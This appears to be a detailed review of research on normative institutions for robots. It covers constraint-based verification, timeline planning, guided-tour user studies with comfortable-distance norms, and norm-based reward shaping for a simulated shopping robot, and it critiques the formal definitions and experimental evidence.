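Tomic and colleagues verify a trajectory by translating the norms into a constraint satisfaction problem, a standard form for which general-purpose solvers exist. Such a problem has variables, possible values for each, and constraints on which values can go together. In a school timetable, for example, the variables are lessons, the values are time slots, and one constraint is that no teacher has two lessons in the same slot. A solution gives every variable a value without breaking any constraint.

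In the translation, each state variable ρ in the shop gets a variable *w*(ρ). Its value is a complete history of ρ, such as "false, true, true, false" for whether Nao is giving something. Each norm becomes a constraint on these histories. For must((*role*, *act*, *art*)), the constraint is

for every *a* ∈ *A*(*role*) there is a *b* ∈ *B*(*act*) such that *w*(active(*b*, *a*)) ◇ ⊤

where *w* ◇ *v* means that the history *w* has the value *v* at some point.

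Let *W* be the set of variables and *C* the set of constraints from the norms. A solution to (*W*, *C*) is a set of histories that together form an adherent trajectory, so the program plans by finding one. To verify a recorded trajectory, the program adds a set *C*′ of constraints that fix each history to what the sensors recorded. According to Tomic and colleagues, (*W*, *C* ∪ *C*′) has a solution if and only if the recorded trajectory is adherent.

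Read literally, the definitions in the later version don't quite achieve this. They let a history cover any interval, but *C*′ fixes its values only during the recording. Suppose Nao pays and Sally runs off with the money. A solver could extend the histories past the end of the recording and add a moment when she hands over the battery. The problem would then have a solution, even though the recorded trajectory breaks N4. Requiring every history to cover exactly the recorded interval would prevent this.

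Complete histories are also impractical as values. If sensors record one state per second for an hour, a single true-or-false variable has 2³⁶⁰⁰ possible histories, a number with more than a thousand digits. Tomic and colleagues therefore assume that each state variable stays constant over stretches of time, and they use one variable for each stretch. In the ordinary sale from the previous section, Nao's "give" behaviour is inactive at time 1, active from 2 to 3 and inactive at 4, so it needs three variables. The whole sale needs 14, and it would still need 14 if every stretch lasted ten minutes. (The printed list has a small gap. It records Nao's "take" as inactive at time 1 but gives no value for times 2 and 3. No norm depends on the missing values.)

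Because time in this model comes in whole steps, every trajectory satisfies the assumption, in the worst case with stretches of one step each. However, the assumption saves work only when values change rarely. The value of "give" changes rarely, but the coordinates of a moving robot change at every step.

A program can check the order of two actions by comparing when their stretches start and end. For N9, each stretch in which Nao gives something must end before any stretch in which it takes something begins.

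The "use" norms translate less faithfully. Their definition lets Nao pay partly with cash and partly with a card if both count as payment. The constraint in the later version requires one object for the whole trajectory, so it rules out the mixed payment. The general constraint in the earlier version allows a different object for each stretch, which is closer to the definition. The difference doesn't affect the trading example, where only cash counts as payment.

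### A sale and a refund

Tomic and colleagues demonstrate verification with two four-step stories. In the first, the ordinary sale, Nao pays cash and receives a battery. The second, a refund, is identical until time 4, when Sally gives the cash back instead of handing over the battery.

| Norm | Sale | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| N1: the buyer must pay | satisfied, Nao gives at 2 and 3 | satisfied, Nao gives at 2 and 3 |
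| N2: the buyer must receive the goods | satisfied, Nao takes at 4 | satisfied, Nao takes at 4 |
| N3: the seller must receive the payment | satisfied, Sally takes at 3 | satisfied, Sally takes at 3 |
| N4: the seller must give the goods | satisfied, Sally gives at 4 | satisfied, Sally gives at 4 |
| N5: what the buyer pays with is the form of payment | satisfied, cash | satisfied, cash |
| N6: what the buyer receives is the goods | satisfied, battery | broken, cash |
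| N7: what the seller receives is the form of payment | satisfied, cash | satisfied, cash |
| N8: what the seller gives is the goods | satisfied, battery | broken, cash |
| N9: the buyer pays before receiving the goods | satisfied, 3 is before 4 | satisfied, 3 is before 4 |

Only the sale adheres to the institution. All four obligations hold in the refund even though no battery changes hands, because "must" norms don't depend on the object. Without the "use" norms, a program would accept the refund as a sale.

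Both versions of the paper name only Sally's breach, N8. The table shows that Nao also breaks N6, because at time 4 it accepts its own money rather than the goods, though it seems harsh to count this as a breach. One broken norm is enough for the verdict, so the omission doesn't change the result, but it would matter if a robot had to explain what went wrong or decide who should put it right. Tomic and colleagues later used verification in this more detailed way in their work on learning, evaluating the status of each norm separately while a robot acts.

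The later version also tests verification on real people. Tomic and colleagues placed a Pepper, a humanoid robot, in front of a table in a smart apartment called the PEIS Home. Two people at the table exchanged yellow sponges, which counted as payment, for blue ones, which counted as goods. The team wrote a simple program that turned Pepper's video into values for the state variables. A single variable recorded both whether a person was carrying out a behaviour and which object they were using, so the program could check "must" and "use" together.

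In one recording, the buyer gives the yellow sponge before picking up the blue one, and the trajectory adheres to the institution. In another, the buyer picks up the blue sponge first, which breaks the "before" norm.

The test shows that the method can reach a correct verdict from a camera image. But the paper describes only one recording of each kind and doesn't report how often the program misread what people were doing. Recognising those actions is probably the harder part of the task. The team also supplied the grounding. If Pepper had needed to work out the roles itself, it might have classified the second recording as a valid purchase of a yellow sponge.

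### Why planning is harder than checking

To check a complete recording, a program only has to evaluate formulas whose values it already knows. For N9, it finds the last time Nao pays and the first time Nao takes something, and compares the two. In the constraint problem, *C*′ leaves the solver a single candidate to test. Computer scientists call the equivalent task in temporal logic path checking. *Efficient Parallel Path Checking for Linear-Time Temporal Logic With Past and Bounds* (2012) proves that computers can divide this task efficiently among many processors, so even long recordings should be manageable.

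To plan, the program has to search for a trajectory instead of checking a recorded one. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) gives the standard results for deciding whether any finite sequence satisfies a formula. The problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. If the sequence has a maximum length, the problem is NP-complete, like the search for a good traffic law. These results describe the worst case, and planning a sale with four actions is much easier. They suggest that planning would become difficult with long plans and many interacting norms.

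Searching for a grounding can be easy in a small domain. Nao's shop has three agents, each of whom could be the buyer, the seller or neither, which gives 27 combinations. Only six have exactly one buyer and one seller. The TurtleBot can't give or take anything, which leaves two: Nao buys from Sally, or Sally buys from Nao. Both are admissible, and the model gives no reason to prefer the second, although Nao is the shopkeeper.

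If a program also chose which behaviours count as which actions, it could pass the admissibility test by pairing every action with every behaviour and every artifact with every object, so that a motor would count as money. Making the program plan at the same time would rule out that extreme, because under such a pairing Nao could never pay before receiving. It would still allow a grounding in which Nao pays with a motor, as long as the motor consistently counts as payment, so a designer would still have to specify which pairs make sense.

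### Planning with timelines

For planning, Tomic and colleagues used an existing timeline-based planner. A timeline is the history of one state variable, divided into stretches of constant value called tokens. A plan for the shop would contain a timeline for Nao's giving, another for its taking, and so on. The planner looks for a set of timelines that satisfies a list of synchronisation rules.

*Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) describes the usual form of these rules. A rule states that for every token of one kind, there exist certain other tokens at suitable times. A rule can also leave out the "for every" part, in which case the tokens have to exist unconditionally. Designers use unconditional rules for goals and known facts. Three of the trading norms could look like this:

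| Norm | Possible rule for the planner |
|---|---|
| N1, the buyer must pay | There is a token in which Nao gives something. |
| N5, the buyer pays with the form of payment | For every token in which Nao gives something, there is a token that covers the same period and in which the object it uses is cash. |
| N9, the buyer pays before receiving the goods | For every token in which Nao takes something, there is an earlier token in which it gives something. |

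The rule for N9 differs from the 2018 definition, which requires every payment to come before every taking. That definition has two "for every" parts, but a rule of this form has only one. The table's rule matches the one that seemed best for a simple shop in the previous section. The 2018 paper doesn't print the planner's version of N9, so the planner may have used a different meaning of "before" from the one in the formula.

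The planner can start with empty timelines and add whatever the rules require. N1 to N4 require four tokens: Nao gives, Nao takes, Sally gives and Sally takes. The "use" norms supply the objects, and N9 puts Nao's giving before its taking. If the planner reaches a contradiction, such as two tokens that must each precede the other, it goes back and tries something else.

These nine norms alone don't produce a sensible sale. In the following plan, every norm holds:

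1. Sally takes the cash and gives the battery.
2. Nao gives the cash.
3. Nao takes the battery.

Sally takes the cash before Nao has offered it, and Nao takes the battery when nobody is giving it. The planner needs further rules about the physical world, such as one that somebody must hold out an object before someone else can take it. Timeline-based planners accept such rules in the same form as goals, so a designer can put norms, goals and physical facts in a single list. But the planner then treats "pay first" as strictly as a law of physics. If no plan satisfies all the norms, it returns nothing, even when a small breach would be harmless.

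According to *Synthesis of Timeline-Based Planning Strategies Avoiding Determinization* (2024), deciding whether a timeline-based problem has any solution is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case the memory a program needs grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This result, too, is for the rules in their most general form, and the trading example uses very little of what they allow.

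In both versions of the 2018 paper, a program called the Institution Manager connects the institution to the robots. According to the later version, users enter an institution, a domain and a grounding. The manager checks admissibility, translates the institution into rules for the planner and sends the planned behaviours to the robots. It then uses feedback from the robots to verify that their behaviour adheres to the institution. Tomic and colleagues call this approach "planning via verification", because the planner tests timelines against the norms as it builds them.

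### The letter game

The earlier version tests planning on a children's game. *Children Playing with Robots Using Stigmergy on a Smart Floor* (Pecora, Saffiotti and Khaliq, 2016) describes the floor that makes the game possible. Stigmergy is coordination through marks in a shared environment, as when ants follow each other's scent. The marks here are radio tags in the floor, which the researchers use to guide robots, track people and let the two interact.

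The runner has to say a matching word at each letter before moving to the next, and wins by visiting every letter. The catcher follows and wins by reaching the runner before the runner moves on.

Tomic and colleagues describe the game as an institution with two roles, three actions (Catch, Navigate and SayWord), one artifact (Letter) and these norms:

- must((Runner, SayWord, Letter))
- must((Runner, Navigate, Letter))
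- must((Catcher, Catch, Runner))
- use((Runner, SayWord, Letter))
- at((Runner, SayWord, Letter))
- exactly one runner and one catcher

In the first demonstration, a TurtleBot was the runner and mbot11 the catcher, and four positions on the floor, A to D, counted as letters. The planner produced a plan and the Institution Manager sent it to both robots. Four seconds into the game, the TurtleBot was driving to D while mbot11 followed it.

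The norms omit most of what makes this a game. They do not require the runner to speak before moving on or specify how either player wins. As the previous section showed, the printed "must" requires only one word from the runner, not one for every letter. The planner could therefore comply by sending the TurtleBot to A with mbot11 behind it, having the TurtleBot say "apple", and leaving it there indefinitely.

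To require every letter, the designer would have to replace the formula for SayWord with something like

∀*a* ∈ *A*(Runner) ∀*o* ∈ *O*(Letter) ∃(*b*, *t*) ∈ *B*(SayWord) × *I* : active(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = ⊤ ∧ usedObject(*b*, *a*)(τ(*t*)) = *o*

This requires that, for each letter, the runner at some moment says a word that uses it. The domain also needs a correction, because its list of possible positions contains A, B and C but not D. On a strict reading, no state could record the TurtleBot speaking at D, its destination.

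The model can express an obligation to try only by pairing the action with a behaviour that amounts to an attempt. For the catcher, the grounding pairs Catch with following, so mbot11 fulfils must((Catcher, Catch, Runner)) by following the runner for a moment, even if it never reaches the runner. If the designer tightened the norm to require an actual catch, the catcher would violate the institution in every game that the runner won, although a player who tries and fails to catch the runner breaks no rule of the game.

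The planner also schedules both sides together, setting where the runner goes and when the catcher follows, so their moves are coordinated more than competitive.

In the second demonstration, a child played with mbot11 in place of the TurtleBot. Tomic and colleagues replaced one pair in the role grounding, Runner and the TurtleBot, with Runner and the child, and left the institution unchanged.

This shows that a planner can turn an institution into behaviour on real robots, and that a person can take over a role without anyone rewriting the norms. It shows little about how much work the institution saved. The catcher only had to follow the radio-tag reader that either runner carried. Because of the floor, the two runners were already interchangeable for mbot11, so an ordinary program for following the reader would presumably have handled the change just as easily. The paper doesn't compare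 the two approaches. It also doesn't report the number of games or a success rate, so it's unclear how reliably the system worked.

### Changing the buyer and the goods

The later version replaces the game with trades, which test regrounding somewhat better because the robots have to do more. After the scenario in which Pepper watched two people, Tomic and colleagues made a Pepper the buyer, kept a person as the seller, and changed the goods from a blue sponge to a black battery box. In a final scenario, one Pepper bought from another. The nine norms stayed the same throughout, and only the grounding changed.

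The same institution therefore covered trades between two people, between a robot and a person, and between two robots, which supports the claim that norms can apply to mixed groups. The evidence for reuse across settings is weaker, because all the trades took place in the same apartment and used the same two behaviours, "pick" and "give". Tomic and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept. Like the letter game, it has no success rate and no comparison with robots programmed directly.

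The guided tour, with its leader and followers, is a test with more movement. Tomic and colleagues used one institution for bringing visitors to a large room and another for showing them round it. In the second phase, one robot describes each object while another moves about and points it out. A central planner made the plans, and the robots controlled their own behaviours. The team ran the tour in simulation with two groundings that used different robots and objects. They also simulated the visitors, using a model of how pedestrians move, so the experiment didn't test how people would respond to being guided by robots. The team planned a user study to find out whether people find robots more acceptable when they follow human norms.

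Real people also complicate planning. An adherent plan for a sale has to include the seller's actions, because N3 and N4 require her to take the payment and hand over the goods. When the seller was a person, the Institution Manager could send only the buyer's part of the plan to Pepper and had to rely on her to do the rest. If she had taken the yellow sponge and left, the Institution Manager could have reported that the sale no longer adhered, but the 2018 paper doesn't describe what Pepper should do next.

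## From a vague norm to a robot's speed and distance

A planner decides when each of a robot's behaviours starts and stops. That is enough for a norm like "pay before you take the goods", since Pepper's actions, such as handing over a sponge, have a clear start and end. A guide robot that should keep a comfortable distance from its visitors needs more than start and stop times, because it has to keep that distance while it drives down a corridor, and how hard it should steer away changes as people walk.

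Norm semantics can define compliance with such a norm as a set of trajectories. If 1.6 metres is comfortable, the set contains every trajectory in which the robot never comes closer than that to a visitor it is guiding. But the set doesn't specify how the robot should steer when someone is suddenly 1.5 metres away, and a planner can't compute this in advance because the visitors' paths are unknown.

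In *Towards Norm Realization in Institutions Mediating Human-Robot Societies*, Wasik, Tomic and colleagues address this with norm realization, a set of rules that turn an active norm into parameter values for a behaviour. They tried it with real visitors on the guided tour they had earlier run in simulation. A planner still decided when each behaviour ran, and norm realization set the distances.

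### Five kinds of rule

A parameter is a setting of a behaviour. In a small example from the paper, the behaviour MoveInteract has two parameters, speed (0, 0.3 or 0.5 metres per second) and light colour (green or blue). A robot can therefore carry it out in six ways, and a norm restricts which of these it can choose.

In the guided tour, a leader robot drives ahead, the visitors walk behind it, and a follower robot brings up the rear. One norm is that followers should keep a comfortable distance from the humans while guiding them. The follower applies it with five kinds of rule, which it runs through again and again as it drives:

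| Kind of rule | What it determines | For the comfortable-distance norm |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement rule | whether the norm is active | It is active if the follower knows where the visitors are and they are following the leader. |
| Choice rule | which parameters the norm changes | It changes the weight of a push away from each visitor. |
| Value rule | what values they get | The push has a range of 1.6 m for an adult and 2.2 m for a child. |
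| Application rule | how the behaviour uses the values | The formation behaviour adds the push to the follower's velocity. |
| Outcome rule | whether the robot has satisfied the norm | It has if it is at least 1.6 m from every adult and 2.2 m from every child. |

The requirement rule supplies something that the institution's norms lacked. A seller who must hand over goods unless the shop is closed needed an invented qualifier before, but here the designer can write the closure as a condition. Roelofsen (2020), in *An Institutional Approach to Normative Distributed Robotics*, later moved conditions into the norm itself, as in "when close to a human, robots must respect personal spaces". (Roelofsen is Wasik under her married name, and this is her doctoral thesis.)

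The push works like a spring that stiffens as the follower gets closer. Let *d* be the distance to a visitor, Δₐ the range of the push, Δ_c a shorter distance at which a collision is imminent, and *K*₀ a constant for its strength. Between the two distances, the weight is probably meant to be

*w*(*d*) = −*K*₀ / (*d* − Δ_c)² + *K*₀ / (Δₐ − Δ_c)²

The printed formula has a minus sign where this one has a plus. With the plus, the push starts at zero when an adult comes within 1.6 metres, which fits Wasik and colleagues' description of the weight as changing continuously. The minus would make the push jump to 2.9 metres per second at that distance.

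The follower multiplies *w* by the displacement from itself to the visitor and adds the result to its velocity, so a negative weight drives it away from the visitor. For adults, *K*₀ is 1.0 and Δ_c is 0.55 metres, so an adult 1.5 metres away adds about 0.3 metres per second, and an adult 1.2 metres away adds about 1.75 metres per second. For children, *K*₀ is 1.2 and Δ_c is 0.65 metres, so a child 1.5 metres away has about the same effect as an adult 1.2 metres away.

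The push from an adult begins at 1.6 metres, which is also the limit in the outcome rule, so the follower doesn't react until it has broken the norm. In later experiments, Roelofsen added a margin so that the robot starts moving away before it enters anyone's personal space.

A second norm requires the followers to hold a configuration that keeps the humans behind the leader. Here the choice rule selects the "bias", a list of desired offsets between the robots. The value rule places the follower 1.6 metres from the visitors if they are adults and 2.0 metres if they are children, and doubles the distance if there is only one visitor. The follower satisfies this norm if it is within 0.65 metres (the robot's width) of its place.

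When there are several children, the two norms conflict, because the follower's place is 2.0 metres away and the comfortable distance is 2.2 metres. The tolerance of 0.65 metres lets the follower satisfy both by standing slightly out of place. No children took part in the experiments.

### Where 1.6 metres comes from

Robotics researchers usually take personal distances from two models. Proxemics, which the anthropologist Edward Hall set out in *The Hidden Dimension* in 1966, divides the space around a person into zones whose edges give a robot distances to respect. Roelofsen puts the edge of the intimate zone at 0.45 metres and that of the personal zone at 1.2 metres. The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, predicts how a person will move when somebody comes too close. It describes pedestrians as if forces drew them towards their goals and pushed them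 away from each other and from obstacles.

Both models had already shaped robot formations in simulation. In *An Institutional Robotics Approach to the Design of Socially Aware Multi-Robot Behaviors*, Wasik, Martinoli and Lima used institutions to change a formation's shape and path when robots had to accompany people or block a passage.

The guided tour's values also came from tuning on simulated pedestrians, which followed the social force model. The team did not ask people how close a robot could come before they felt uncomfortable, so 1.6 metres is a reasonable guess. It is well outside Hall's personal zone, which may be sensible for a wide robot that approaches from behind.

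The guess is at least easy to replace. In this model, a designer can pair an artifact with data as well as with a physical object, so the grounding can set a different distance for each visitor.

### Guiding real visitors

The real tours started in a corridor in Örebro and ended in a robotics laboratory. The leader and the follower were both MBots, and the leader wore a scarf so that people could tell them apart. In the laboratory, the leader took over pointing out the objects, and a Pepper described them. The visitors carried radio tags so that the robots could locate them.

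In the main experiment, 40 researchers and students aged 19 to 46 took the tour in pairs, for a total of 20 runs. Half were told beforehand what each robot would do, while the others were told only to follow the leader. The team kept the comfortable-distance and formation norms active throughout the guiding phase, which lasted about 24 seconds.

The follower kept its distance of 1.6 metres on average. But the outcome rule applies to every visitor at every moment. An average can hide breaches, because runs in which the follower stays well back offset runs in which it comes too close. Roelofsen's thesis describes the same result more cautiously, saying that the follower respected the distance in most trials.

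The results for the formation norm were much worse. The follower took three seconds to get into position and then satisfied the norm for about five seconds. The error then grew and settled at around 1.5 metres, more than twice the limit of 0.65. Wasik and colleagues attribute this to the follower's speed, which they had capped at one metre per second for safety. Judging by their logs, it was driving at the cap and still couldn't reach its place.

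The control law may have contributed too. In the printed formula, the follower's speed towards its place is proportional to its distance from that place, so it moves only when it lags behind. With one leader and one follower, the lag in metres equals the leader's speed in metres per second. If the leader drove faster than 0.65 metres per second, the follower would break the norm even without a cap. Visitors walking in between also pushed the follower back, which would have increased the error.

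This makes the success of the distance norm less impressive. A follower that can't keep up with a group is unlikely to crowd it.

A second experiment tested whether the robots could switch between norms. Ten participants took the tour alone, and the team asked each to stop following for about five seconds. When the participant was more than 3.2 metres from the leader, the first two norms became inactive and two others replaced them. One required the leader to wait, so its speed went to zero. The other required the follower to encourage the participant to return, which it did by closing in from 3.2 metres towards 1.0 metre. Once the participant had caught up, the robots went back to the original norms.

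The switching worked as designed, but the experiment can't show that the encouragement worked, because the participants had stopped on request and were going to start walking again anyway. The norm is also odd because the follower gets a visitor moving by making her uncomfortable, relying on the social force model's prediction that people move away from whatever intrudes on their space. This may be effective, but a human guide would probably ask the visitor to move instead.

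### What the visitors noticed

After the main experiment, the 40 participants rated the three robots on five-point scales. They found the follower the least natural and least understandable, and did not notice that it was obeying social norms. Pepper, which stood still and talked, received the best ratings.

Explaining the robots' behaviour beforehand made no significant difference overall. The informed participants understood the follower's role better but rated the leader as slightly less understandable, less natural and less comfortable to be around. Wasik and colleagues suggest that people may judge a robot's behaviour subconsciously, so an explanation has little effect. With 20 people in each group, the study could also have missed a modest effect.

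The survey doesn't support the hope that explicit norms make robots more acceptable, but its results are hard to interpret. The team compared a norm-following robot with two robots that had different jobs, and Pepper also had a different body. They didn't test the same follower without norms, which might have received even lower ratings. The formation norm also placed the follower behind the participants, who had been told to follow a robot in front of them, so they could hardly appreciate tactful behavior they couldn't see. For most of the walk, the follower was also out of position, so participants were rating a robot that was breaking one of its two norms.

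Wasik and colleagues accept that people responded poorly to these norms in this situation, and conclude that designers should always check norms against what users expect. They add that explicit norms make such a result easier to address, because a designer can change or replace a norm without rebuilding the robot's behaviour. This is a fair point, and the outcome rule also helped by showing which norm had failed and by how much. But the paper doesn't report a redesigned norm or a second survey, so we don't know whether better norms would have pleased people more.

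### The same robots with and without norms

Roelofsen's thesis includes the missing comparison, though for a different task. Three MBots drove in a triangular formation around an arena while people doing their own tasks walked between marked points. In one condition, the robots had no social norms and only avoided collisions. In the other two, they had the same institution, with values for a school in one and a warehouse in the other. In the school, the robots kept 1.5 metres from a person in the role of a child and 1.2 metres from a teacher. In the warehouse, they kept 1.2 metres from a visitor and 0.8 metres from a worker. They also drove faster in the warehouse than in the school.

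In a first set of runs, Roelofsen classified encounters from video. Without norms, 21% of 29 encounters were "offensive", meaning that a person was visibly distressed. With norms, 6 to 7% were. The robots also left their formation more often with norms, as one would expect of robots that make way for people, and their average formation error rose from 0.33 metres to about 0.5.

For the survey, 38 people then tried all three conditions in random order, without knowing which was which. Each rated the robots from 1 to 5 after every trial:

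| What people rated | No norms | School norms | Warehouse norms | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 3.40 | 3.56 | 3.60 | no |
| Sociability | 3.53 | 3.96 | 3.94 | yes (*p* = 0.04) |
| Legibility (how easy the robots were to understand and anticipate) | 3.04 | 3.30 | 3.18 | no |

Norms made the robots seem friendlier and more likeable, but there is no good evidence that they made people more willing to accept the robots or better able to understand them. Even the sociability result is not strong, because three independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result about 14% of the time if norms made no difference.

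The participants' direct comparisons at the end gave clearer results. Asked to choose among the three trials, 76% picked the school robots as the most social, 71% as the friendliest and 61% as the most intelligent. Half of the participants also matched all three labels (non-normative, social and efficient) to the right trials. Unlike the visitors on the guided tour, most of these people could tell when robots were following norms, probably partly because they met the robots face to face.

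The warehouse robots did much worse in this comparison than in the individual ratings. On a score that combined all the choices, they got 0.82, about the same as the robots with no norms (0.84) and far below the school robots (3.34). 47% of participants called them the most confusing. The warehouse and the school had the same institution, so apparently having norms is not enough, and the values matter at least as much.

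Roelofsen tested the norms together, so it is harder to say which ones people liked. The normative robots kept their distance, adjusted their speed, made sounds, changed their facial expressions and turned their heads towards people they passed. The school robots also said "hello" on first meeting someone and "sorry" when they came too close. Several participants said they liked the apologies and smiles, while others found the sounds annoying, and one reported, "A robot apologized, after which it collided with my foot."

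Speech can't be the whole explanation, since Roelofsen switched it off in the warehouse and those robots received almost the same sociability rating as the ones that spoke. Distance may have contributed. Robots without norms spent a median of 0.55 seconds per participant within 0.45 metres, while the median for the school robots was zero. Only a study that switched the norms on one at a time could separate these effects.

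The school robots still broke their distance norm in most trials, at least briefly. If two people passed a robot, one on each side, the push away from one could drive it towards the other. The rules use only people's current positions, and Roelofsen suggests adding predictions of where they will go next.

### How much a designer has to rewrite

Both the paper and the thesis describe norms as "plug-and-play". The school and warehouse experiments support this for values, because the robots behaved noticeably differently without any change to the norms or the driving code.

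Applying a norm to a new behaviour takes more work. In another of Roelofsen's experiments, people led a group of robots that moved either in a formation or as a flock, in which each robot keeps its spacing from its neighbours without a fixed place. The requirement and outcome rules were the same for both, since whether a robot is too close to someone doesn't depend on how it drives. But Roelofsen had to write separate choice, value and application rules for each behaviour, because a flock has no bias to adjust and a formation has different weights.

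Someone who understands the behaviour's parameters therefore has to rewrite three of the five rules for each new way of moving. Roelofsen thinks a tool that generates the rules automatically for any robot would be close to impossible, and proposes that researchers share ready-made rules for common behaviours instead. She would also like them to pool their findings on the distances and speeds people prefer, which would give designers a better basis than simulated pedestrians for choosing a number like 1.6 metres.

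## Learning to behave from an institution's norms

With norm realization, a designer has to write new rules for every new way of moving. A robot could instead learn to comply by trial and error, with the norms used only to score its attempts. Tomic and colleagues tried this in 2019 with Robby, a simulated robot that has to buy a pack of batteries.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives numbers called rewards, and gradually changes its policy to collect more of them. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, ⟨*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, γ⟩. Here *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions. *P* gives the probability of each next state after an action, *R* gives the rewards, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner tries to maximise its return,

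*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …,

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*. A reward therefore counts for less the later it comes.

The simplest way to teach Robby an institution is to give it a sparse reward of 1 when its trajectory adheres, meaning that it fulfills every norm, and nothing before that. Robby starts out moving at random, so it has to find the battery, pick it up, reach the cash register and pay, all by luck, before it receives any reward. Even then, it can't tell which of several hundred steps earned the reward, a difficulty known as the credit assignment problem. Discounting makes learning harder still, because Tomic and colleagues set γ to 0.99, which shrinks a reward of 1 that is 300 steps away to about 0.05.

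Programmers often add smaller rewards along the way, a technique called reward shaping. Choosing these rewards by hand takes a lot of work, and Tomic and colleagues wanted to get them from the norms automatically.

### A reward for each norm

In this method, a program separate from the learner records what happens and works out whether each norm is fulfilled, violated or neutral. It then rewards Robby according to how these states change. The learner receives only the rewards, never the norms.

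Tomic and colleagues divide 1.0 equally among the norms and pay one share whenever a norm passes from neutral to fulfilled. In the fourth of their five experiments the shop has five norms, so each share is 0.2. Full adherence still earns 1.0. In a proper purchase, Robby collects:

| What Robby does | Norms it fulfils | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| picks up the battery | the buyer must get the goods | 0.2 |
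| pays at the register | the buyer must pay at the place of payment; getting the goods comes before paying | 0.4 |
| leaves through the door | the buyer must exit at the exit; paying comes before exiting | 0.4 |
| has now fulfilled all five norms | full adherence | 1.0 |

Each step also subtracts 0.0001 from the reward, to encourage Robby to hurry. A purchase that takes 400 steps therefore gives a total reward of 2.0 − 0.04 = 1.96. An episode ends when Robby achieves full adherence or after 2,000 steps, so if Robby achieves nothing, the total is −0.2.

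Fixed rewards like these can reinforce bad habits. If Robby pays first, then picks up the battery and leaves, it breaks only the norm about getting the goods before paying. It would still collect 0.8 for following the other four, and might never try anything else. Tomic and colleagues therefore tested two remedies. In one, the partial rewards stop for the rest of the episode once Robby violates a norm. In the other, the episode also ends immediately and Robby starts again.

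Restarting loses nothing in this shop because once Robby has paid without having picked anything up, no later action can put the purchase in the right order, and Robby can't reach full adherence in that episode. Tomic and colleagues also penalize Robby for steps when they restart it, apparently including the steps it would otherwise have taken. Without that penalty, Robby could avoid some step penalties by breaking a norm early.

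If a formula leaves out part of a norm, the reward based on it does too. According to Tomic and colleagues, a buyer should pick up the desired object "and not other objects in the store". But "mustUse" doesn't rule out other objects, so if Robby can carry two things, it could take a drill and a battery, pay once, leave, and still earn the full reward. Only the step cost discourages it from taking the drill.

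### Do the bonuses change what is best?

A robot trained with extra rewards might learn to pursue those rewards at the expense of the original goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when this can't happen. The extra reward for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ should have the form

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

where Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number. Over an episode of *n* steps, nearly all the terms cancel, because whatever Robby gains on entering a state it gives back on leaving. The total is

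γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the potential of the final state *s*ₙ is zero, the total is −Φ(*s*₀) whatever Robby does, so the best policy does not change. Any other form of extra reward may change the best policy, and ruling that out requires knowing more about the particular problem.

The guarantee depends on the condition on the final state, which is easy to overlook. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that if episodes can end in states with different potentials, shaping adds different amounts to the returns of different policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a similar condition applies when episodes end at a time limit, as Robby's do after 2,000 steps.

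The norm bonuses don't satisfy these conditions. An obvious potential function would assign 0.2 to each fulfilled norm. Robby would then gain 0.198 for picking up the battery, lose 0.002 on every step while carrying it to the register, and lose 0.6 on leaving the shop. In the actual scheme, Robby keeps its bonuses. Tomic and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' result but don't claim that their bonuses meet the conditions.

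Robby can't earn the same bonus repeatedly, because under the printed formulas a norm that has stopped being fulfilled can't become fulfilled again in the same episode. But that isn't enough for the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which trajectories a learner prefers.

Suppose the shop had two registers and closed at a fixed time. If Robby uses the register near the door, it completes the purchase half the time, and otherwise the shop closes while it is still holding an unpaid battery. If it uses the register near the shelves, it always manages to pay but gets out of the door in time only 40% of the time. Ignoring step costs and discounting, the two choices are worth:

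| Register | Full adherence only | With bonuses |
|---|---|---|
| near the door | 0.5 | 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10 |
| near the shelves | 0.4 | 0.4 × 2.0 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 1.16 |

The bonuses therefore reverse Robby's preference. This may not be bad, since most shopkeepers would rather find a customer inside at closing time who has paid than one who hasn't, while the reward for full adherence treats both cases as complete failures. But a designer should choose that trade-off deliberately, and a bonus of 0.2 for every norm simply weights them equally.

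In the five-norm shop that Tomic and colleagues simulated, the problem seems harmless. Full adherence earns nearly 2.0, while Robby can collect at most 0.6 if it neither adheres nor breaks a norm. In settings where the problem matters more, the bonuses could be repaired. Norm states depend on history as well as the current state, but *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that a potential can too. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes how to calculate potentials automatically when a small state machine tracks progress through a task, and norm states could be used in the same way. The repair could slow learning, though. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions* drops the zero potential at the end because giving up the guarantee can make learning faster.

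### Policies that see "goods" instead of a battery

Robby senses the shop through seven rays that point in different directions. Each ray detects what it hits and measures how far away that is. At every step, Robby receives 162 numbers that encode these readings, its velocity, which behaviours it has already carried out, and which objects it is near or holding.

If the designer changes the grounding so that a box counts as the goods, a policy trained on these numbers will still make the robot fetch the battery, so it has to be retrained. Tomic and colleagues considered giving the learner the norms and the grounding as extra inputs, but that would have made the inputs longer and learning harder.

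Tomic and colleagues used the grounding as a filter. When a ray hits the battery, the program finds in the grounding that the battery counts as Goods and reports "Goods, at this distance". For everything the grounding doesn't mention, it reports only one number per ray, which indicates that something is there. The grounding also translates outputs in the other direction, turning the policy's choice of GetGoods into "pick". The result, which they call an abstract policy, needs only 39 inputs, about a quarter of the original number.

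This saves the robot from having to learn that screwdrivers don't matter, because the designer has already left them out of the grounding. A programmer could presumably do the same by picking the relevant inputs by hand. The institution has the advantage that the selection follows from a description somebody has to write anyway, and changes automatically when the description does.

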